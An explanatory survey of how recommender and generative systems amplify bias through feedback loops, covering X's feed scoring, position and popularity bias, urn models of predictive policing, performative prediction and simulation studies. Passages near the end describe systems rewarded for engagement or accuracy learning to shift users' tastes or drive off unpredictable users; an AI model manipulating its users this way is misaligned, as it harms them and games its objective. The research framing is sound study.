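# Bias feedback loops in opaque ranking, recommendation and generative systems

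## How a ranking system learns from its own effects

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, usually by predicting how that user will react. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, shop pages and music queues, and learn from the reactions they collect. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that recommended content now makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on online platforms. A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes the data or the people that later shape its output. Generative models, which produce text or images, can also form feedback loops, because developers train them on web text that includes the writing of earlier models. An initial bias may grow with each pass through the loop, and people outside the company running the system usually cannot observe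 this.

### One post, one cycle

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because X publishes code for it. Suppose a nurse posts a complaint about hospital parking charges, and a reader who does not follow the nurse opens the app soon after.

The system first selects candidate posts. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code in May, one component collects recent posts from accounts the reader follows, and another searches everyone else's posts. The search turns the reader's past activity into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose lists best match the reader's. If the reader has lately replied to posts about hospitals, the nurse's complaint has a good chance of being picked. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted. *A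 Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts per request. Fifty remain after scoring, and 35 reach the feed.

A neural network adapted from Grok, a language model by the company xAI, estimates how likely this reader is to react to each candidate in each of many ways. The reader might like the post, reply, repost it or follow its author, but might also mute, block or report. The system multiplies each predicted chance by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

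score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted chance of the action)

In the August code, according to the same blog post, a like weighs 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model gives the nurse's post a hypothetical 4% chance of a like from this reader, 1% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.01% of a report. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.0234, which add up to 0.0666. Another rule multiplies the total by 0.75 because the reader does not follow the nurse, leaving about 0.05. After other adjustments, such as a cut for repeated posts by one author, the system sorts the candidates, and the nurse's post might land in the ninth slot.

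The reader stops there and replies. The platform logs the reply along with other users' reactions that day. Engineers later retrain the model, updating it on data gathered since the last version, and the reply becomes evidence that similar readers respond to similar posts. X's description ends with the finished feed, so the logging and retraining steps here follow De Pasquale and colleagues' account of general practice, in which recommender models learn from the recorded interactions of many users.

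The log contains no reactions to the thousands of posts the system did not show, since users cannot reply to posts that never appeared. Reactions therefore depend on exposure, meaning that the system put an item in front of a user, whether or not the user reacted. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) point out that a missing reaction may mean either that the user dislikes the item or that the user does not know it exists.

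The problem has a simple formal statement. A developer would like a model with a low average error over every possible pair of user and item:

true error = (1 / number of all pairs) × Σ over all pairs of error(prediction, real reaction)

In practice the developer can average only over the pairs in the log. On a platform with a million users and a million posts, where each user sees 500 posts, the log covers 0.05% of the pairs, and the previous version of the system chose which ones. These pairs are far from a random sample, so their average differs from the average over all pairs by more than chance. Chen and colleagues note that even a very large log does not remove this difference.

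Other automated decisions also determine which data the system receives. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a hiring algorithm that learns only about the skills of people the firm hired, and a policing algorithm that registers crime only where officers patrol. On a feed, this can leave a mistake uncorrected. If the model wrongly predicts that the nurse's posts will bore this reader, the posts stay hidden, and the log never receives the reply that would have corrected the model. One partial remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing items for which the model's predictions are uncertain. X's August code includes a modest version that can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around slot 15 or 16.

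### Four routes back

A system's output returns to it as input by four routes, and the fastest is through a single user's history. X's model takes the reader's past likes and replies as an input, so the reply to the nurse can change a later feed before anyone retrains the model. Similarly, someone who watches two videos about a dripping tap might get plumbing videos for a week. This can happen without any change in the user's tastes because, as Pagan and colleagues observe, the time people spend on some kind of content depends on what the system suggested to them. Sometimes the suggestions do change their interests, as when a run of news articles shifts a reader's opinion.

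Because users share a training log, one person's reaction affects what strangers are shown. Suppose an online shop suggests a case that customers often buy with a certain phone. When some customers accept, their purchases raise the count behind the suggestion, so the shop has stronger evidence for making it to the next customer. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of suggestion to explain how popular products become more popular, since rules based on purchase counts mostly involve products that are already popular.

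People who post also adapt to what the system rewards. A home cook, for example, notices that twenty-second clips reach ten times as many viewers as full recipes, and stops filming full recipes. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators moving in this way towards formats and topics, including emotionally charged ones, that draw reactions. This changes the supply of content, so a platform that replaced its model tomorrow would still have mostly clips to rank.

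A feedback loop can form without a ranked feed when developers train models on generated text. For example, a travel site might publish a chatbot's description of a small town that gives the wrong century for its church. If a web crawler then collects the page for training data, the next chatbot can learn the error from what looks like an independent source.

Pagan and colleagues, who reviewed 27 papers on automated decisions, distinguish five feedback loops by the part of the process a decision affects: which people turn up, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, what outcome follows, and which data train the model. These distinctions help in choosing a repair. Suppose a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers and they stop using it. Studying the remaining users more closely will not help, because the data no longer include the people who had the problem.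 Pagan and colleagues also find that a loop can reduce bias, so showing that a loop exists does not prove that it amplifies bias.

### Bias, and compared with what

Chen and colleagues complain that papers in this literature usually define "bias" vaguely and contradict one another; even "selection bias" has several meanings. A workable definition is departure from a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a system is biased. Suppose that a model chooses and orders the posts in someone's feed, and 30% of them favour one political party.

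| Baseline | Party's share under the baseline | Verdict on a feed with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed: posts from followed accounts, newest first | 20% | Too much of the party |
| Available supply: everything that people posted that day | 40% | Too little of the party |
| The user's stated wishes | 30% | No bias |

None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and depends on whom the user follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. The available supply includes spam and posts in languages the user cannot read. Stated wishes require a survey, and people do not always choose what they say they want. Amplification is how much more often content appears in an algorithmic feed than in a stated comparison feed, so researchers who report it have made a substantive choice in picking the comparison.

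Klimashevskaia and colleagues recount a field test on a North American retailer's site that shows the same ambiguity in real sales. The recommender raised sales of niche items above their earlier level, but it raised sales of popular items even more. Niche items therefore lost market share, and the overall diversity of sales fell.

Popularity bias, the best-studied bias of recommender systems, means showing already popular items more often than users' own tastes would justify. Some researchers instead compare recommendations with the popularity that items already had in the data, and others count any emphasis on popular items over niche ones as bias. Klimashevskaia and colleagues add that some imbalance is natural, since certain products are better or cheaper and certain songs appeal to more people.

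Position bias is the tendency of items placed higher to get more reactions because more people look at them. Chen and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which users examined only the first few items of a list. Users may also overrate the top items because they expect the system to put good ones there. A model that doesn't account for position will treat ten replies to the nurse's post in slot nine like ten replies to a post in slot two. If fewer people looked at slot nine, a larger share of them replied, so the model underrates the nurse's post.

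A feed has a political skew when one side's content gets more exposure than it would under the baseline. This can happen even if no line of code mentions politics. If one party's supporters reply more readily than the other's, a weight of 5 on predicted replies will favour the posts those supporters answer. Unequal treatment of groups can arise in the same indirect way, and can affect a system's users or the people whose work it ranks. Chen and colleagues cite research in which women saw fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than men did, and other research in which book recommenders favoured male authors.

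De Pasquale and colleagues argue that exposure would stay unequal even if a system predicted every reaction perfectly, because readers pay most attention to the top of a list and a tiny difference in score can decide which post goes there. A post that scores 0.051 ranks above the nurse's post at 0.050, and may get far more than 2% more readers. If the argument is right, some of the inequality comes from ranking itself, and only changing how the system allocates places could remove that part.

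### What outsiders cannot see

Opacity means that outsiders cannot see or understand how a system produces its results. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity, all of which X's feed has had: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise among the people affected, and machine learning too complex for even experts to understand.

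X, formerly Twitter, has slowly become less secretive about its ranking system. When it first released ranking code in 2023, Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release "highly redacted, incomplete". The August 2026 release went further. X described it as "the code that affects a post's visibility" in the For You timeline, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, and added a tool that shows people the labels that may limit their reach.

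People without expertise can still misread a ranking system's weights after they are published. One claim that circulated used the correct weights, 234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, but wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chances that one viewer will report or like a post, not the reactions the post has already received. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would hardly affect the ranking.

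The system's complexity is still an obstacle for readers who avoid this mistake. X reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so no rule in the code sets out which posts suit which readers. The network learned that from past reactions and stores it as numbers. An engineer could print every one of them and still have no explanation a person could follow for why a post appeared in the ninth slot.

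Outsiders who study feedback loops usually lack three kinds of information that matter more than the code. The first is the log of who saw what, in which position, and how they reacted. The second is the set of posts that the system considered but did not show. Without it, nobody can tell whether a feed is one-sided because of the ranking or because of the supply of posts. Disclosure laws can narrow these two gaps. The third kind is what would have happened under a different ranking. No law can provide this, because each reader saw only one feed, and even the company does not know the alternative until it runs an experiment.

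Researchers work around these gaps with several methods, each suited to a different question. In a mathematical model or simulation, they specify the users, the ranking and the log, so no data are missing. They can show that a loop would amplify a bias under certain assumptions, but not that any platform meets those assumptions. Laboratory experiments measure how far an artificial ranking, or a machine's advice, changes real people's choices. Researchers audit live platforms with sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users who behave in a given way, and record what the platform shows them. Records of real use show what people saw and posted, but they mix the effect of the ranking with the users' own tastes. Randomised experiments on live platforms can separate the two by assigning people to different rankings at random and measuring later differences between the groups, which show the ranking's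 effect over the test period. For generated text, researchers can train a series of models on one another's output and measure what changes from one model to the next. Company disclosures, such as X's table of weights, can show what the designers built a system to favour.

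## Mathematical models and simulations of the loop

Position bias alone can create a loop that never corrects itself. Suppose a page shows two equally good posts, one above the other. Everyone looks at the top slot, and half of the visitors look at the second. A tenth of the people who look at a post click on it. After 1,000 visitors the expected clicks are:

top slot: 1,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 100

second slot: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50

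The site puts the post with more clicks on top, so the order stays the same, and the next 1,000 visitors add about 100 clicks to the top post and 50 to the lower one. After a million visitors, the site has a very precise estimate that one post gets twice as many clicks, but the difference still comes entirely from the slots. Even a better post can get stuck in the lower slot. If 15% of the people who looked at it clicked, it would get only 75 clicks per 1,000 visitors. It would need a click rate above 20%, double the top post's, to move up. When the posts are equally good, dividing each post's clicks by the number of people who looked at it gives the correct click rate, 10% for both. Propensity weighting applies the same idea to real logs.

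Luck can decide which post gets the top slot. Suppose the posts start with equal clicks and the site re-ranks them after every visitor. Each visitor widens the lead by one click with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and narrows it by one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that a lead of n clicks ever disappears is (0.045 / 0.095)ⁿ, which is about 47% for a lead of one click and 0.06% for a lead of ten. A few early visitors can therefore determine the order that later visitors see.

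### Urns and police patrols

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of how success makes further success more likely. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

After three draws the urn holds five balls. The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, each with probability 1/12, for a total of 1/4. By symmetry, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two, three or four red balls. Likewise, after 1,000 draws every number of red balls from 1 to 1,001 is equally likely. Each new ball changes the red share less as the urn fills, so the share settles, but it can settle at any value. In one run out of five, one colour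 ends up with more than 90% of the balls.

The urn and the two-post page reward a lead differently. In the urn, a colour with 51% of the balls gets 51% of the draws, so on average its share stays the same and early random differences persist. Starting with more balls tends to keep the final share closer to half. With ten of each colour, it lands within about 11 percentage points of half in roughly two runs out of three. On the page, a post that leads by a single click gets the whole benefit of the top slot, so the leader always ends up with about two thirds of the clicks, and chance determines only which post leads. If nobody looked at the second slot, the leader would end up with all the clicks.

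*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses this urn to model software that decides where to send police. One officer covers two areas and visits one each day, with a probability equal to that area's share of logged crimes. A crime found on the visit goes into the log, which is the same as adding a ball of that area's colour to the urn. Nothing is logged for the other area.

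If both areas have the same crime rate, this is a Pólya urn that runs slowly, because many visits add no ball. The long-run split of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts, and further patrols do not push it toward an even split. But Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1.

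The second area's share of the log tends to rise towards 100% because its expected share of new entries is always slightly higher than its share of the existing log. When patrols are evenly split, the next logged crime comes from the second area with probability 0.11 / 0.21, or 52.4%. When the second area has 90% of the log, the probability is 90.8%.

Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which here means a split of about 48 to 52. For a shop testing two advertisements, sending all the traffic to the one with the 11% click rate would be the right result. A feed lies between these cases, since a platform may want to show the better of two posts more often without hiding the other.

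Police logs also contain crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. With rates of 10% and 11%, the first area would eventually lose its whole share without reports. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula instead gives it a long-run share of about 46.4%, against a correct share of 47.6%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

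They also ran the urn with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, and a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use differed much less between the two, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of patrols. When the log held only discovered crimes, that area's share went to 100%. It also went to 100% when the second area was one that started with 379 balls. Discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visited the area brought the shares close to the correct values. An area with 90% of the visits, for example, lost 90% of its entries.

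Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 separate runs. Its behavior was less regular than the urn's. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates. With the same filter on its input, they fluctuated around those rates. The urn proof explains why such a system can go wrong, but it does not predict exactly how a more complicated system will behave.

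### When retraining settles down

Urn models describe a system that counts, but a more general theory covers any model whose predictions change the data on which its developers later retrain it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

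Write θ for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. Write D(θ) for the data that people produce once a model with those settings is in use. The loss measures how badly the model does on a piece of data, so lower is better. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A model is stable if this rule returns the same settings. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

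ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the data can move when the settings change by one unit. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and therefore the direction in which training moves the settings. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point, so one choice of settings fits the data clearly better than the others.

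The proof compares two models. Retraining both leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size, wherever the process began. Intuitively, people's reactions to a model change the data, and retraining changes the model in response. If people react weakly enough, each change is smaller than the last.

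A numerical version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples illustrates a stable model. Suppose that 70% of one group of users would click on a video if predictions had no effect, but the system promotes the video to people predicted to click. Suppose also that the actual click rate is then 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model that predicts 70% produces a rate of 74%. Retrained on that result, it predicts 74% and produces 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction and the click rate agree. The rate for a second group, which starts at 30%, moves in the opposite direction.

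At that point predictions match outcomes even though the system has raised the click rate by five points, so a match does not show that the system left people's behaviour unchanged. The stable model also does not have the lowest loss. If loss is the average squared error, the stable model scores 0.1875, while a model that predicts 83.3% produces a click rate of 76.7% and scores 0.1833. The second model overestimates the click rate, but it also makes users more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the overestimate raises it. The optimum in this theory is best for whoever chose the loss, but not necessarily good for users.

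A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case with a single setting θ, which ranges from −1 to 1. The loss is −θz + θ²/2, β and γ are both 1, and every data point z equals 0.75θ. This makes ε equal to 0.75, so retraining is certain to settle.

When θ starts at 1, the data point is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. The best setting for those data is θ = 0.75, with an expected loss of −0.28, so retraining looks like an improvement. But once the new model is in use, the data point falls to 0.5625 and the loss is −0.14, which is worse than the original −0.25. The next round moves θ to 0.5625 and the loss to −0.08. Each round lowers the loss on the latest data, yet the process converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest value in the range. Miller and colleagues show that this can happen whenever ε lies between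 γ/2β and γ/β. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas win approval only from people who already share them.

When people react too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 if it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction then switches between 1 and 0 forever. A route planner could behave like this if every driver avoided whichever road it marked as busy.

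*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a mixture of models can be stable even where no single model is. In the alternating example, if a system switched at random between predictions just above and just below one half, each outcome would occur about half the time, so both predictions would be nearly the best available. The result holds without any assumption about how the data respond to the model.

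The condition is difficult to apply to a real feed. Perdomo and colleagues expect the decision-maker usually not to know how data respond to a change of model, and so not to know ε. Their proof also requires a curved loss with a single lowest point, which the large neural networks behind modern feeds generally lack. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports later results on retraining for neural networks. It also warns that methods for reaching stability may favour models whose data vary less, which can increase bias.

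Perdomo and colleagues' framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use. This assumption matters more for recommendation because it means, in effect, that a year of watching one kind of video does not change what people want next.

### When tastes themselves move

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a minimal model in which exposure changes users' opinions. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1. The system shows material at 1 to anyone above 0.5, and material at 0 to everyone else. The opinion then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what the user saw. If the fraction is a tenth, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds. Occasionally showing a random item keeps opinions away from the extremes, but it lowers engagement, because the simulated users engage most with what they already agree with. De Pasquale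 and colleagues add that real users also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, which this model leaves out.

In that model, everyone drifts because the authors made opinions follow exposure. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked more generally when interests run to extremes. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number that can change after each showing. In the simplest case,

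next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where k and b are constants. If k is slightly negative, repetition pulls the interest towards a fixed level. If k is positive, the gap from that level grows exponentially. With b at zero and k at 0.1, an interest of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten showings. With k at −0.1 it becomes 0.35.

The result extends to users who respond partly at random. Interest eventually wanders arbitrarily far from where it began if there is always some chance of a rise above a certain threshold and some chance of a fall below it. If the steps are also limited in size, and the average push away from the middle stays above a fixed minimum, the interest goes to one extreme and never comes back. Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild, but the proof doesn't show whether real people's interests meet them. For example, someone who tires of a song after hearing it every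 day has a negative k.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interests do run away. The system had 100 items and showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and a showing without a click changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They compared five recommenders, here from the fastest drift to the slowest:

| Recommender | How it chose the five items | Drift |
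|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knew which interests would grow fastest and showed those items | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Drew a plausible click rate for each item from past clicks and showed the highest | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Gave extra credit to items it had rarely shown | Fourth |
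| Random | Ignored the user | Slowest |

The user's interests thus drifted faster under a system with perfect knowledge of their tastes than under the two learning methods, and fastest under the system that maximised long-run engagement. Even random choice produced some drift, since showing any item repeatedly changed these interests. Exploration slowed the drift, except that adding a little random noise to the oracle sped it up by helping the system find items whose appeal grew quickly. Steadily adding new items helped more. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under the random recommender and both learning methods, but not under the two oracles.

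A system rewarded for long-run engagement can gain by shifting users' tastes, even if nobody instructed it to do so. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening videos and 20% of celebrity videos. Each celebrity video shown raises the click rate for celebrity videos by one percentage point, up to 60%, while the rate for gardening videos stays the same. A system that maximizes only the next click always shows gardening videos and gets 30 clicks per 100 videos. A system that maximizes total clicks over the 100 videos shows celebrity videos from the start. It gets fewer clicks at first but about 52 in total.

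Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can improve its score by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Whether training leads the system to the second option depends on details that look harmless. In one of their tests, a program had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made that guess less accurate, but it removed all the randomness from the other number in the next round.

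Ordinary training produced the correct answer. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This could produce a high rate of the mistake that looked deliberate, even though the measure of success had not changed. The copies were compared at the end of each interval, when those that had earlier made their surroundings easier to predict were ahead. In a simulated news recommender, the same technique made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the possibility of drift into that simulation, so it shows how a training method can exploit that possibility but not how much room for drift exists on a real platform.

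A system can exploit the loop by losing users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues mention a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. In a simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. Each round, it finds something to recommend to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, and everyone else leaves. New users resemble those who stayed. The first group shrinks to a small minority, even though no individual's taste changes.

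*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating how a recommender system would shift users' preferences before it goes live. The method learns from past user behaviour how preferences respond to recommendations, then simulates the effect of a new system. It compares the predicted preferences with a reference, such as the user's initial preferences or those they would develop under random recommendations. In simulations, penalising departures from the reference kept preferences significantly closer to it, whether the systems maximised immediate or long-term reward.

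Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method needs an assumed rule that links what people want to what they choose. A wrong rule would give wrong estimates of preferences even if it predicted clicks well. The choice of reference also involves a value judgement, because people's tastes can change for good reasons, and a penalty on every change would treat a new interest in opera as harm.

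### Simulated users and repeated retraining

Simulations can follow whole populations through many rounds of retraining, while proofs usually follow one user or two items. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items each round. In each round, every user picked one item they had not picked before, based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. When two items were equally appealing, one in second place carried 57% of the weight of one in first place, and one in tenth place carried 16%.

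Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the list. Four were realistic and ranked items by overall popularity, by item attributes, by the choices of a user's friends, or by matrix factorization, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from who chose what. The other two were a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true tastes. In one condition the system trained once, after 50 rounds, and ran for another 50. In the other it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

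To see whether users became more alike, Chaney and colleagues divided the number of items that two users had both chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two people with ten films each and five in common score 5/15, or a third. The team compared these scores with those under the ideal order, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

When the systems were trained only once, similar users became slightly too alike, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, the overlap between similar users rose beyond the ideal level in all four realistic systems and kept growing, without users liking their choices correspondingly more. Ranking by popularity made the whole population most alike, and ranking by attributes made it least alike. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

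Since tastes were fixed, the retraining must have caused the extra similarity. Each version of the system treated choices influenced by the previous list as evidence of what people wanted. The finding about enjoyment is less secure. These users already knew, on average, 98% of what an item was worth to them, so recommendations could add very little. A person facing millions of unfamiliar songs has more to gain from them.

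Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started instead from real data, about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the film recommendation site MovieLens. They ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films that a user had not yet rated. User-based nearest neighbours relied on the ratings of the 50 most similar users. Bayesian personalised ranking learned to rank films a user had rated above films the user had not. In each round, simulated users accepted films from their lists, and the program generated plausible ratings for those films and retrained the algorithm on the enlarged data.

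The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, most steeply under Bayesian personalised ranking. The share of films that appeared in at least one user's list fell. Mansoury and colleagues also give a short argument for why popularity should rise. Let N be the number of ratings in the log and K the number that a round adds. If the recommended films are more popular than the average film in the log by an amount d, the log's average popularity increases by

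K × d / (N + K)

and the next round starts from this higher level. The argument holds only while d stays positive. It therefore explains how an existing popularity bias feeds itself, but does not establish that every algorithm has one.

Women's profiles changed more than men's. Men had supplied 75% of the ratings, so the algorithms drew mostly on men's choices, and the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the initial population. Mansoury and colleagues note that the recorded profiles changed, but the simulation did not include users' actual tastes. Whether a simulated user accepted a film depended only on its place in the list. A real user who disliked war films could turn down a highly ranked one, and such refusals would slow the drift.

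### The diversity paradox

Some researchers find that recommenders broaden the range of things each person consumes but narrow the range that users consume collectively, which is called the diversity paradox. This can happen when many people are introduced to the same thing, which is new to each of them. Other researchers find that individuals' choices narrow as well. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

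The study used two datasets of repeated consumption. The Amazon dataset covered purchases from 2018 to 2020 and was reduced to 1,021 regular users and 1,448 items. The dataset from the music site Last.fm covered listening from 2006 to 2008 and was reduced to 366 users and 9,254 artists. The study trained eight recommenders on the first months of each dataset, then simulated two years with monthly retraining.

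The main parameter was the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks the next item from the system's list of 20. A rate of 0 meant that users ignored the list, and a rate of 1 meant that they chose only from it. When users did not pick from the list, they chose from a set of candidates in which 40% were popular with everyone, 40% came from their own history, and 20% were unfamiliar items picked at random.

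Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated, so a higher value means less diversity. They calculated it for each user and for the whole population's consumption. A listener who plays three artists ten times each scores 0, and one who plays one artist 28 times and the other two once each scores 0.6.

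At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had clearly lower individual Ginis, meaning more diverse listening. On Amazon the differences were small. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each adoption rate through time, individual diversity fell steadily at every rate and on both sites. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini after 1 month | Individual Gini after 24 months |
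|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the last column, users who follow more recommendations have more diverse habits, but habits narrow along both rows. With a higher adoption rate, diversity starts lower and still declines. A study that compares heavy and light users of recommendations on one date can therefore miss a decline that affects both groups.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in diversity to the feedback loop, but diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 0, where users never followed a recommendation. Part of the decline must therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves, since four fifths of their candidates are items that they or many others have already consumed. The recommender may add to the decline, but the similar slopes at all adoption rates suggest that it does not add much.

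The measure depends only on how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they have already tried. If the listener who played three artists ten times each tries a fourth artist once, the Gini rises from 0 to about 0.22, which counts as a loss of diversity. Some of the decline could therefore come from people sampling new things without adopting them as favourites.

The results for the whole population are stronger because they clearly depend on the adoption rate. On Amazon, the collective Gini under SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for broad patterns in who bought what, rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In one comparison, coffee had 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets had 86% fewer. SpectralCF and two other algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchases.

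On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little, and the overlap between users rose by at most 15%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already knows, even brought new listeners to niche artists. The same eight recommenders could therefore concentrate demand in a shop but barely affect it on a music site, where the catalogue was larger and users initially had less in common.

### How much depends on the assumed user

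Some conclusions in this field depend on stronger assumptions about people than others. The two-post example assumes only that lower slots get less attention, which eye-tracking studies support. The urn proofs assume that the system records events only in the places it monitors, which is a property of the software. Claims that tastes become extreme depend on a rule for how tastes respond to exposure, and changing the sign of that rule reverses the result. Claims that people's choices converge fall in between. They do not require tastes to change, but the size of the effect depends on how closely users follow the list. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one standard model of choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity.

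Chong and Abeliuk (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems*, tried to avoid such assumptions by using opinions people had already given. Their data came from Jester, a site where visitors rated up to 100 jokes. They trained recommenders on 500 people's ratings and then treated about 4,000 others as new arrivals, each of whom received one recommendation. If the person had rated the recommended joke, the program looked up that rating. In one condition, it added the new ratings to the training data after every 100 people.

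Recommending jokes by average rating, with retraining, distributed recommendations more unequally than any other method compared. That result did not come from a rule about users' tastes. But the ratings were fixed before the simulation began, so simulated users could not grow tired of a kind of joke, be influenced by other users' opinions, or rate a joke higher because the system had recommended it. Measuring such reactions requires showing different rankings to real people.

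## Laboratory experiments on rankings and machine advice

### Eight versions of one music chart

A real music market runs only once, so nobody can tell how much of a hit song's success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several copies of the same market at once. Their website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by almost unknown bands. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults.

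The site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. Since every world had the same songs and similar visitors, differences between the final charts had to come from chance and from how people responded to the counts.

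Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In autumn 2004, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so the download count was the only clue to a song's popularity. From December, people in the eight worlds saw a single column sorted by downloads, which also gave popular songs better positions.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and the sorted chart increased the inequality further. To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another differs by four percentage points. These differences were larger between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and the sorted chart made the differences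 between worlds larger. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

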